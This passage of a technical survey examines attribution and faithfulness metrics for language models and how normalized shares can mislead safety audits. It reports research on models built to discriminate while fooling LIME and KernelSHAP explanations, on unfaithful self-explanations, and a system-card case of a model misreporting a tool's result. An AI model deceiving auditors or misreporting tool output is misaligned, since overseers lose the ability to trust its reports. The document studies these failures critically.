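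This is good evidence that influence usually puts features in roughly the right order, so cases like N may be uncommon. It doesn't show that influence measures the size of an effect, because a rank correlation ignores size, and they also divided each change by the later feature's original activation. A feature that drops from 0.001 to 0 counts as much as one that drops from 10 to 0. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because Ameisen and colleagues point out that interventions with attention frozen, as in these experiments, are almost certain to confirm direct connections. Only the effects further along the chain test the graph.

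A broader check applied the same disturbances to the original model and to the model that the graph describes, then compared their responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The match worsened over further layers, much more for the size of the responses than for their direction. These graphs are therefore more reliable about which features matter than about how much they matter.

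### Attribution flow

A method published in 2026 also divides edges by a total but then restores the scale. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues trace circuits, small parts of a network that carry out a task, using the model's own neurons. They need no imitation of the MLPs, so there are no error nodes, although they still freeze attention. They call the weight of an edge its attribution flow:

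flow from s to t = (edge from s to t / value of t) × attribution of t to the output

The first part is the share of t's value that comes from s, and the second is how much t contributes to the output. In the example, P's flow through T is (3.0 / 0.1) × 0.1 = 3.0, and N's is −2.9. They sum to T's contribution of 0.1. Removing N would raise the logit by 2.9, which matches N's flow. P's flow is larger than the effect of removing P, because T cannot fall below zero. If every effect were a thousand times smaller, the flows would be too.

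T's attribution is its value times the slope of the output with respect to T, so dividing by the value cancels it, even when the value is as small as 0.1. The flow is therefore the edge times that slope.

Cancellation can still hide neurons earlier. In their case study on state capitals, Arora and colleagues keep only neurons whose attribution is at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. If that sum were 50, the cutoff would be 0.25, which would remove T before the flows through it could be calculated.

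The follow-up paper, *ADAG* (2026), gives a formula in which these attributions sum to the output itself, as in LRP. An answer driven by the model's prior rather than its input therefore still gets a full set of attributions.

### The circuit faithfulness ratio

Researchers usually evaluate a circuit by switching off the rest of the model and checking how much of the behavior remains. Arora and colleagues use sentences such as "The parents", where the next word should be "are" and not "is". Their measure m is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. To switch off a neuron, they set it to its average value over a dataset. The faithfulness of a circuit is then

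faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

where "nothing" means that every neuron in question is off. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 for nothing and 3.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is 90%. About 200 neurons were enough to bring it close to 100% on this task.

The denominator of faithfulness is a total effect, and reporting only the ratio hides its size. Suppose that m is 0.05 for the full model and 0.04 with all of these neurons off, so the full model does barely better. A circuit with an m of 0.049 still has a faithfulness of 90%. The ratio is also unstable when the denominator is this small. A circuit with an m of 0.06 would score 200%, and one with an m of 0.03 would score −100%.

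Faithfulness scores sometimes fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied sentences whose beginnings are easy to misread. In a small model, one circuit had a faithfulness of 0.20 and another had 3.48. The second value could result from a small denominator or from a circuit that leaves out components working against the behavior, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the ratio alone.

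That paper averages the ratios of individual examples, which makes small denominators more likely to distort the score. If the circuit recovers 3.6 out of 4 on one sentence and 0.05 out of 0.01 on another, the ratios are 0.9 and 5, and their average is 2.95. Arora and colleagues average the numerators and denominators separately before dividing, which gives 3.65 / 4.01, or 0.91.

Faithfulness scores also depend on how components are switched off. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reevaluated a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small and found that reasonable alternative methods could move its score above 100% or below 0%. Switching components off at every token position, rather than only at those the circuit specifies, consistently lowered faithfulness.

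A circuit can also match the full model on one prompt by coincidence. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that two very different functions can have the same value at one point, much like the lending models in Bilodeau's theorem. Adding the right connections to such a circuit can worsen its match on that prompt while bringing it closer to the model overall.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures how far each circuit's next-token probabilities diverge from the full model's, instead of using the ratio. It compares each circuit with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, because even a random set would match the model well if the model hardly depended on any of its connections. All 75 circuits in the study matched the full model more closely than any of their random counterparts did.

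Lists of the most important components, like shares, can hide that the underlying scores don't differ. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the top ten attention heads in two versions of a model that predicts proof steps. The lists had an average overlap of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. But many heads had tied scores, and the program had broken the ties by head number. When Sheng and Fu broke them at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

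### Different meanings of "completeness"

Readers need to check what "completeness" means in each of these papers, because Arora and colleagues use the word in two senses.

| Where the term appears | What it means | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Shapley values | Scores sum to the output minus the baseline output | exact equality |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Share of the important nodes' input that does not come from error nodes | 1 |
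| Arora and colleagues, on attribution | Each layer passes back the same total, called conservation in LRP | exact equality |
| Arora and colleagues, on circuits | Share of the behavior that remains after switching the circuit off | 0 |
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Accuracy that remains without the circuit | close to 0 |

A completeness of 0.80 is fairly good for an attribution graph but bad for a circuit, where it means that most of the behavior doesn't depend on the circuit.

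## Measurements that keep the size of the effect

Finding a total effect takes only two runs of the model, but the experimenter has to choose what replaces the input and how to measure the change in the output. Different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Withholding a document or swapping it

Suppose a language model answers a question about a document. A withheld-input test measures how much the document raised the probability of the answer:

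1. Run the model with the document and save its answer y.
2. Add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the document, the question and the earlier tokens of the answer.
3. Remove the document, keep the question, and score the same answer again.
4. Subtract the second sum from the first:

change = log₂ P(y | question, document) − log₂ P(y | question)

The result is in bits, and each bit is a doubling of the answer's probability. If the document raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the result is 2 bits. The result isn't divided by a total, so a tiny effect gives a tiny score.

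It is best to score the whole answer by summing the changes across its words. In "Paris, on the Seine", the word "Seine" is easy to guess after "Paris" even without the document, so removing the document changes its score little. The sum also includes the change for "Paris", which captures the document's influence on "Seine" through "Paris".

A swapped-input test replaces the document with another of the same kind and compares the model's full next-token distributions. One common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

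KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) × log₂ [P(t) / Q(t)]

P is the distribution with the real document, Q is the distribution with the other one, and the sum runs over all tokens t in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical.

The two tests can disagree. Model C from the worked example has a "yes" logit of 0 on an empty prompt and 4.0 on any text. A new model, E, outputs "yes" by default and changes its answer only if the review contains criticism. The first three columns of numbers give the probability of "yes", and the last two give the test results for "brilliant moving film".

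| Model | Empty prompt | "Brilliant moving film" | "Terrible dull film" | Change when withheld | Divergence when swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.97 bits | 0 bits |
| E | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0 bits | 5.56 bits |

Withholding the review suggests that C used it and E did not. Swapping it for another review correctly shows that the content matters to E and not to C. Withholding more reviews corrects the result for E, because withholding a negative one changes the probability of its answer "no" by 5.77 bits, but it doesn't help with C, which gains 0.97 bits from every review. Swaps can also miss an effect, since replacing "brilliant" with "wonderful" would change neither model's answer, so some of the replacements should call for a different answer.

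### Information measures

Translation researchers needed such measurements because a model that receives the preceding sentences may still translate each sentence on its own. *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2021) introduced a measure called conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI), which averages the effect of context over a dataset. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) applies it to single sentences and words as pointwise CXMI, or P-CXMI:

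P-CXMI = log [ P(y | x, C) / P(y | x) ]

Here x is the source sentence, C is the context and y is a given translation. This is the withheld-input test again, but only the context is withheld. In one of the paper's examples, an English speaker mentions tools in one sentence and refers to them as "they" in the next. The Portuguese translation of "they" has to be the feminine "elas", because the Portuguese word for tools is feminine. If "elas" had a probability of 0.2 without the earlier sentence and 0.8 with it, its P-CXMI would be 2 bits.

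The paper uses one model for both probabilities, since a difference between two models could have causes other than context. It trained this model with zero to three sentences of context, so missing context was not unusual for it. *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (2024) warns that CXMI values can't be compared between models with different numbers of parameters, and mainly uses their sign. It also runs a swapped-input test, comparing translation quality with the correct context and with random context.

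Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, fine-tune two copies of a model. One copy, g′, learns from inputs and their correct labels. The other, g, learns from the same labels with an empty input. The pointwise V-information (PVI) of an example is

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

where V stands for the family of models and y is the correct label, which may differ from the model's own answer. The average over a dataset estimates the V-information.

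The copy without inputs learns how common each label is, which corrects the misleading result for C. Suppose 90% of reviews are positive, so that g gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. If C served as g′, a positive review would score log₂(0.982 / 0.9), or 0.13 bits, and a negative one log₂(0.018 / 0.1), or −2.47 bits. The average is −0.13 bits, so C no longer appears to have learned anything from the reviews.

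A fixed unit also makes results comparable. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that predictions started to go wrong at a PVI of roughly 0.5 bits on each of three datasets. But PVI measures how useful an input is to a family of models after training, not whether a deployed model used it. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) adapts the measure to prompting.

Inseq can print P-CXMI, KL divergence and in-context PVI next to its attribution scores, as Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2024) describe in *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit*. Subtracting a token's P-CXMI from its log-probability with the context gives its log-probability without the context. One Inseq command first uses a measure such as KL divergence to find the generated tokens that depend on the context, then attributes those tokens. This order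 makes sense because it avoids dividing a very small effect among the inputs.

### Deleting parts of the input

Deletion tests show which parts of an input can be removed without changing a model's answer. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) describes a test called input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word from a question for as long as the model's answer stays the same. A reading comprehension model that still had the full paragraph kept its answer with only 2.3 words of the question left on average. It answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly when only "did" remained, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People's scores fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 on the reduced questions.

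Another paragraph gave the practice sites of two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos. When the question was where the Broncos practiced, the first word removed was "Broncos", and the model's confidence in the correct answer stayed the same. Feng and colleagues consider this a fault of the model, not the attribution method, since a low score for "Broncos" was accurate. Replacing the name with "Panthers" would have been a stronger test, because the correct answer would have changed.

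These models are much older than today's language models. The effect also occurred in image classifiers. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found some that made confident predictions with 95% of the picture masked.

Current language models may also keep their answers because they already know them. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of facts about a person and asked for a biography based only on those facts. They deleted the facts that an attribution method had linked to one sentence of the biography, had the model write a new biography, and used another model to score whether the new text still supported that sentence. A score of 1 means the new text supports the sentence, and 0 means it contradicts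 it.

| Facts deleted | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by Rezaee and colleagues' method | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Chosen by matching words | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Chosen at random | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Rezaee and colleagues attribute the fairly high scores in the first two rows to the models' ability to write plausible text from memory. This is probably part of the explanation, but the scoring formula leaves out the option "neither supports nor contradicts", so a biography that no longer mentions the deleted fact could score around 0.5 without any help from memory. Scoring biographies written without any facts would show how much of the score comes from memory.

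Their log-probability results include such a comparison. They scaled the log-probability of the original sentence so that it was 1 with all the facts and 0 with an empty prompt. Deleting the facts chosen by matching words lowered it to 0.20 for Llama and 0.25 for Gemma. The probability of the exact sentence therefore depended heavily on these facts, even though the rewritten biographies often remained compatible with it.

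Sarti and colleagues tested more directly whether a model was answering from memory. In one example, a small language model answered a question about Hawaii, and the retrieved documents received little attribution. They then asked the question without the documents, and the model still answered correctly.

Most chatbots sample their words at random, so two answers to the same prompt can differ by chance. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes distribution-based sensitivity analysis to deal with this. The method estimates how sensitive a model's output is to each input token, without access to the model's internals or assumptions about how the outputs are distributed.

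A permutation test shows whether a document affects a model's answers. Suppose the model gives five answers with the document and five without it, and we measure how much the two groups differ. Ten answers can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. If the document has no effect, the real split has only a 1 in 126 chance, about 0.8%, of showing the largest difference. With enough samples, even a trivial effect will pass the test, so the size of the difference still needs to be reported.

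### Why researchers normalize deletion scores

Raw deletion scores can mislead when researchers use them to judge how good attributions are. A common score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which deletes words in a chosen order and averages the drop in output:

AOPC = (1/N) × Σ [ f(x) − f(x without the first i words) ]

The sum runs from i = 1 to N, the number of words. Comprehensiveness is the AOPC from deleting the words with the highest attribution scores first, and it should be high. Sufficiency is the AOPC from deleting the words with the lowest scores first, and it should be low.

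*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) compares two linear models whose correct attributions are known. One has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the cumulative drops in output are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and comprehensiveness, their average, is 0.75. The other has weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and its comprehensiveness is 0.90. Both sets of attributions are perfect, but the second model scores higher because it relies on fewer inputs.

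Trained models differ even more. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest AOPC that any order of deletion could achieve averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is therefore nearly perfect for the first model and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compared AOPC across models, and they propose rescaling it:

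NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

This normalization changed how models ranked, sometimes drastically. For comprehensiveness on news articles, the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.25. The ranking of attribution methods within a single model changed much less, with correlations of at least 0.81, so Edin and colleagues consider normalization unnecessary there. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the words, and 12 words have 479 million orders. An approximate search took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens.

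In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a different unfair advantage in a test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and measures how close the output stays to the original. If one method gives three tokens scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.45, 0.3 and 0.15, each token's share of the total is the same, but the test keeps an average of 1.8 tokens for the first method and only 0.9 for the second. The first method can do better on the test simply because the model sees more of the text.

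As a remedy, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected fraction of tokens. For a fraction of one half, the scores in the example become 0.86, 0.47 and 0.17 for the first method and 0.64, 0.51 and 0.35 for the second. Both methods now keep 1.5 tokens on average, but the first keeps its top token more often. Scale therefore still affects the result, even though the expected amount of text is equal. Huang and Chan may not see this as a flaw, because they want scores that work as well-calibrated probabilities.

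### When the upper and lower limits nearly coincide

NAOPC has trouble when the order of deletion hardly matters. The table applies AOPC to the logits of three models from the worked example.

| Model | Drops in the best order | Highest AOPC | Lowest AOPC | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4, 3.6, 4.0 | 3.33 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.0024, 0.0036, 0.0040 | 0.00333 | 0.00200 | 0.004 |
| C | 0, 0, 4.0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4.0 |

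With the correct order, A and B both get a perfect NAOPC of 1, although the review has almost no effect on B. B's score is also much more sensitive to small errors, since an error of 0.0005 in the average drop changes A's NAOPC by 0.0004 and B's by 0.375. For C, the formula divides zero by zero, and the published algorithm does not check for this.

Nearly equal limits show only that the order of deletion doesn't matter. The input can still have an effect, as in C, whose total effect is as large as A's. The total effect is the drop after the last deletion, which every AOPC calculation already includes, so reporting it requires no extra computation. Huang and Chan's test has a similar weakness, because it divides by the change in output when every input embedding is set to zero.

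NAOPC is still the right tool for comparing how well attributions rank words in different models. It was not designed to measure whether the words mattered to the model, so a high score is not evidence that they did.

### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

Deletion tests usually look only at the order of the scores. Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, point out that adding a constant to every pixel's score therefore leaves the result unchanged. Their alternative, Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), reveals an image step by step, starting with the pixels that have the highest scores. It tracks two curves, the model's probability for the correct class and the share of the total absolute attribution revealed so far. The average gap between the curves is a penalty:

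MAS = average probability − average gap

For a picture of a warplane, a version of Integrated Gradients had an average probability of 0.992 and a penalty of 0.183, so its MAS was 0.992 − 0.183 = 0.809. Guided Backprop had 0.975 and 0.067, so its MAS was 0.908. Walker and colleagues prefer the second map because it has less noise. But Guided Backprop's maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights, so a high MAS can't replace that randomization check.

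The "magnitude" in MAS is relative. Walker and colleagues don't want multiplying every score by a constant to change the result, and they rescale the probability curve to lie between 0 and 1. If this stretches the curve over the full range, models A and B get the same MAS. A's curve rises faster than its attribution shares, but the penalty exactly cancels this advantage. B's curve matches its shares almost exactly, so it gets almost no penalty.

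### Deleted inputs are unlike the training data

The main objection to all these tests is that a sentence with missing words, or an empty prompt, is unlike anything the model learned from. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Hooker and colleagues showing that a drop in output can come entirely from the altered input being unusual. Slack and colleagues showed that such inputs also make deception possible. They trained models that discriminate on real data but not on the unusual inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

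One reply to this objection is to train the model on incomplete inputs, as with the translation model trained on varying amounts of context. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their reading model to be uncertain about reduced questions. They could then reduce questions only to an average of 5.0 words, up from 2.3, and the model was no less accurate on normal questions. This supports the objection, because it suggests that some of the model's original confidence came from a lack of training on such inputs. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so it can't be used to audit a model that people already rely on.

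Random masking, as in the test that Huang and Chan improved, avoids removing a fixed set of words. But it still sets whole embeddings to zero, so it reduces the problem at best. A generative model could instead fill the gaps with plausible text, but Sarpong and Commey note that someone then has to validate that model too.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the language model itself to fill the gap. They compare the probability of a response r given the full prompt p with its probability when token i could be anything that fits the rest of the prompt:

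Aᵢ = log [ P(r | p) / Σ P(r | p with token t at i) × P(t at i | rest of p) ]

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and the scores are not normalized. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is" and 0 if another country replaces "France". If the model gives "France" a probability of 0.2 in that position, the denominator is 0.18, and the score is log 5, or 1.6. If an earlier sentence makes "France" 99% certain, the score drops to 0.01. A score near zero can therefore mean that the rest of the prompt already implies the token, rather than that the model ignores it. In tests on eight small models, most tokens with scores near zero were easy to guess from the context.

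For a whole document or image, the simplest way to answer the objection is to swap it for another real one. Each replacement is an ordinary input, although it may not fit the question. The objection also matters more when the output changes a lot than when it changes little. The strangeness of an input can explain why withholding an image changed the output, but rarely why the output stayed the same. Model E is an exception, because its default answer happens to match its answer to the real review. Bilodeau and colleagues' argument for running the model repeatedly is also strongest when the alternative inputs could really occur.

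### A reporting checklist

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution. It asks authors to report:

1. the model and the output explained, such as a logit or a probability
2. what counts as an input part, and whether the scores were normalized, clipped or made absolute
3. the baseline
4. how the method represents a missing input part
5. the integration path or sampling strategy
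6. which axioms the method satisfies
7. the approximation error and the number of samples
8. the result of a randomization check
9. a measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known weaknesses that apply

The second item would make clear that the attributions are shares, which many studies leave unclear. But no item requires the total effect, so a study could meet every item and still report attributions for an input that hardly mattered. One of Sarpong and Commey's two model reports describes Integrated Gradients on an image classifier. It includes the blur of the baseline image, the 200 integration steps and an error below 1%, but not the logit for the real image or for the baseline. Adding these two logits to the third item would let readers calculate the total effect.

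## Safety conclusions drawn from attributions on language models

Omitting the total effect does the most harm when people use attributions to decide whether a model is safe to rely on. They may conclude that the model answered from the evidence in its prompt, that it did not rely on a forbidden cue, that one passage caused a refusal or a harmful answer, or that the model's explanation of its own answer is faithful. The invented cases below show how normalized shares can support each of these conclusions even when the total effect refutes it.

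### Answering from the evidence

Suppose a security team gives a language model a server log and asks whether anyone broke in. The model answers "no" with a probability of 97.1%. With the log blanked out, the probability is still 97.0%, so the log barely affected the answer. The attributions explain the logit of "no" minus the logit of "yes", which is 3.50 with the log and 3.48 without it. The entry "0 failed logins" scores 0.016, and the other two entries score 0.003 and 0.001. Normalizing these scores gives "0 failed logins" a share of 80%, which makes it seem that the model based its answer on that entry.

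Withholding the log shows that the model didn't need it for this answer. The team also needs to know whether its answer would change if the log recorded a break-in, since the model may be like model E, which kept its default answer unless the review contained criticism. The team can find out by swapping in a log that records one.

*Did the Model Use That?* labels information influential if the answer it supports appears at most once in four samples generated without it, and non-influential if that answer appears at least three times. Cases with two appearances are left unscored. These labels are coarse. A document that raises the probability of the answer it supports from 0.80 to 0.99 would be labeled non-influential about 82% of the time. Information that changes the answer to something other than what it supports is also labeled non-influential, as would be a planted instruction that changes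 a model's answer in a way its writer did not intend.

### A forbidden cue with a 2% share

Suppose a model screens loan applications and should ignore the applicant's name. It accepts an application if the logit of "accept" minus the logit of "reject" is above zero. For one applicant, this difference is −9.9 with a blank application and 0.1 with the real one, so the attribution scores sum to 10.0. The name scores 0.2, or 2% of the total. Without the name, the difference would be −0.1 and the model would reject the application, yet an auditor might well dismiss such a small share.

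If a cue with share s pushes toward the decision, and removing it takes away exactly its score, the decision flips when

s × T > m

where T is the total of the scores and m is the distance between the output and the threshold. Here 0.02 × 10.0 = 0.2, which exceeds 0.1. A share of 40% would be harmless if T were 0.1 and m were 2. Shares alone therefore cannot clear a model of using a cue. In a large set of applications with outputs spread evenly between −2 and 2, removing a cue that adds 0.2 to each would change one decision in 20.

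An auditor can test directly whether the name affects decisions by replacing it with one that suggests a different group, leaving the rest of the application unchanged, and counting how many decisions change. This test needs a control, because language models can react to trivial edits. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that removing a comma can change a model's output, and criticizes existing tests for rarely measuring this sensitivity separately. The auditor should therefore also swap names within the same group. If swaps between groups change 6% of decisions and swaps within a group change 5%, most of the changes have nothing to do with the group. Other details, such as membership in a women's sports club, can also reveal the group, so a model may discriminate even if the name has no effect.

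### Passages that seem to cause a refusal

A homework assistant refuses to summarize an email thread that a student pasted in. A passage that mentions explosives gets 90% of the attribution for the refusal. The logit of refusing minus the logit of complying is 4.60 with the student's text and 4.50 with that text blanked out, so the attribution scores divide a difference of only 0.10. The passage scores 0.09 and the rest of the student's text scores 0.01. Removing the passage would lower the probability of a refusal only from 99.0% to 98.9%. The refusal is caused by the developer's system prompt, which tells the model to decline anything but homework questions. The system prompt gets no score because it is present in both runs.

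To find out whether a passage caused a refusal, one can delete it or replace it with a harmless passage of similar length, sample complete responses, and count the refusals. Complete responses matter because the first token is often ambiguous. "I" can begin both "I can't help with that" and "I can help with that", so an attribution for "I" may not explain why the model refused or complied.

Rare harmful answers are harder to test. If a passage raises their probability from 0.1% to 0.3%, a thousand responses with the passage would contain about three harmful ones, and a thousand without it about one. Chance could easily produce this difference. Computing the probability the model gives a saved harmful answer, with and without the passage, takes only two runs. If the answer is three times as likely with the passage, its log probability is 1.6 bits higher. The result applies only to that exact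 wording, though, and the model might produce the same harmful content in other words.

### Matching attributions for an answer and its explanation

Language models can explain their own answers, and researchers have tried to check these explanations with attributions. In CC-SHAP, a measure that Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, introduced, the idea is that the same input tokens should matter for the answer and for the explanation. It works as follows:

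1. Estimate a Shapley value φⱼ for each input token's contribution to the answer.
2. Divide each value by the sum of the absolute values: rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ |φᵢ|.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results for each input token.
4. Take the cosine similarity between the two lists.

A score of 1 means the two lists of Shapley values, one for the answer and one for the explanation, are proportional, and −1 means they are exact opposites. The division makes the lists comparable, because raw Shapley values depend on the output's probability and on the extra prompt that asks for an explanation. The cosine would remove the overall size of each list even without the division.

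Model B from the worked example barely uses the review it reads. Suppose it answers "yes" and then explains this by quoting the review, and the explanation depends on the review's words as strongly as model A's answer does. If we treat the explanation as a single token for simplicity, the scores are 0.0024, 0.0012 and 0.0004 for the answer and 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4 for the explanation. Normalizing turns both lists into 60%, 30% and 10%, so CC-SHAP is 1, the highest possible score. But the explanation is false, because B would have said "yes" without any review. Withholding the review while B answers would reveal this, and swapping in reviews without the quoted words would test the reason B gives.

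Parcalabescu and Frank regard similar contributions as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, and they describe CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency. The measure needs no edited inputs, and its results varied little between repeated runs.

One of their results suggests that the problem also occurs in trained models. They compared 11 models, including GPT-2, which hardly reacts to edits of its input. On a task that requires common sense to choose between two sentences, GPT-2 reasoned step by step before answering and was right 49% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its answer never changed when the researchers cut its reasoning short, inserted mistakes or replaced the reasoning with dots. Yet its CC-SHAP score was 0.35, the highest of any model in the main results, which cover three tasks. Its scores on the other two tasks were close to zero, so 0.35 may be partly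 chance. Parcalabescu and Frank consider it an advantage that CC-SHAP gives informative scores for such models, but a high score is a poor sign of faithfulness if the answer does not respond to the reasoning.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested CC-SHAP on models whose reasons they had tried to control. For example, they told one copy of a model, falsely, that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. A good metric should prefer the explanation that fits the copy. CC-SHAP did so in 32% to 94% of cases, depending on the task and model, with 50% expected by chance. Both extremes come from one task, where a separate check suggested that the models often had not adopted the false facts. On the other three tasks, the range was 47%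 to 60%. No metric tested beat chance on every task and model.

### Comparing decisions and self-reports inside a model

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, October 2026) compares attributions to a model's components rather than to its input tokens. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with hidden weights for five attributes, such as price and noise. They never trained the model to report these weights. At an early checkpoint, the weights the model reported correlated at only about 0.25 with the weights implied by its choices. At a later checkpoint the correlation was 0.83, although the choices had improved only modestly.

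Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of small adapters, which are added weights that leave the original model unchanged. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character, but one built on the early checkpoint and reported its weights badly, while the other built on the later checkpoint and reported them well. For each adapter, the researchers calculated how much every part contributed to decisions and to self-reports, and took the cosine similarity between the two lists:

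| Comparison | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity, faithful adapters | 0.34 | not given |
| Mean similarity, unfaithful adapters | 0.08 | not given |
| Difference between the means | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.36 |
| Correlation of similarity with faithfulness, 100 characters in one model | 0.197 | 0.006 to 0.375 |

The difference between the groups is clear, but the groups overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues warn that the method can distinguish populations of models but not individual ones. Every faithful adapter also builds on the later checkpoint, so some other difference between the checkpoints could explain the gap. The comparison across characters avoids this problem because it uses only the early checkpoint, but its correlation is much weaker, and similarity accounts for about 4% of the variation in faithfulness. They call this result "a sign of life rather than a standalone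 finding", which seems right.

The scores in each list add up approximately to the adapter's total effect on the task, measured as a KL divergence between the model with and without the adapter. Cosine similarity discards this total, and Atkinson and colleagues report no control for it. This could matter if unfaithful adapters hardly change the self-reports. Suppose an adapter's two parts have decision scores of 3 and 4 and true self-report scores of 0.03 and 0.04, so the true similarity is 1. Estimation errors of 0.05 and −0.04 would change the self-report scores to 0.08 and 0 and lower the similarity to 0.6. The same errors on self-report scores of 3 and 4 would leave it at almost exactly 1. A smaller total could lower the similarity even if the adapter uses the same parts for both tasks.

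An intervention in the study gives stronger evidence for shared parts. Atkinson and colleagues ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the top ones, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover a given fraction. But, like the circuit faithfulness ratio, the recovered effect is a fraction of a total that the study doesn't report. The study could show whether the size of that total explains part of the result by publishing the KL divergence for each adapter and task and repeating the comparison on pairs with similar totals.

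### Testing self-explanations through behavior

One can also check an explanation without attributions by testing whether it predicts what the model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict a model's answers to altered questions, with and without its explanation of the original answer. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Some explanations were still misleading. In one driving dilemma, swapping the pedestrians' genders led a model to swerve, contrary to its explanation.

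*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input in a way that should flip their own prediction, then checked whether the prediction flipped. Faithfulness measured this way rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no such trend among proprietary models, so size may help mainly up to a point. Both tests count changes in actual answers, so a tiny effect can't look like a large one.

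Asking a model what it relied on does not work well yet. *Did the Model Use That?* had 11 frontier models answer questions that came with a user's suggestion and then name any information their answer depended on. When the suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models named it only 1–31% of the time. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 named it in 71% and 55% of these cases, but also in 65% and 23% of the cases where it had made no difference.

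Fine-tuning on labels from the withheld-input test raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86, where chance is 0.50. Balanced accuracy averages the model's accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions. Training the model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning brought the reasoning to 0.74 but left the final answers at 0.50, so a user who sees only the answer would learn nothing about the influence.

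### Attributions in published safety assessments

Few published safety assessments seem to rely on attributions, and the clearest examples involve a model's internal features rather than its input tokens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an attribution graph that bears on whether the model was deceptive in one case. A tool returned 492 for a math problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model claimed the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model intended to mislead.

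In the graph, one route led from the tool's result to the wrong answer, and a competing route led to 491 from a calculation the model had already made while reading the question. Anthropic attributed the model's behavior to this earlier calculation "rather than any intentional deception".

Anthropic reports no effect size for either route in this case and no intervention on them. As Ameisen and colleagues explain, the graph traces a replacement for the model rather than the model itself. Suppressing the features for 491 in the model and checking whether it then reports 492 would test the graph. Even a successful test would show only where the number came from. A deliberately deceptive model would also have to get 491 from somewhere other than the tool, so the graph cannot rule out intent.

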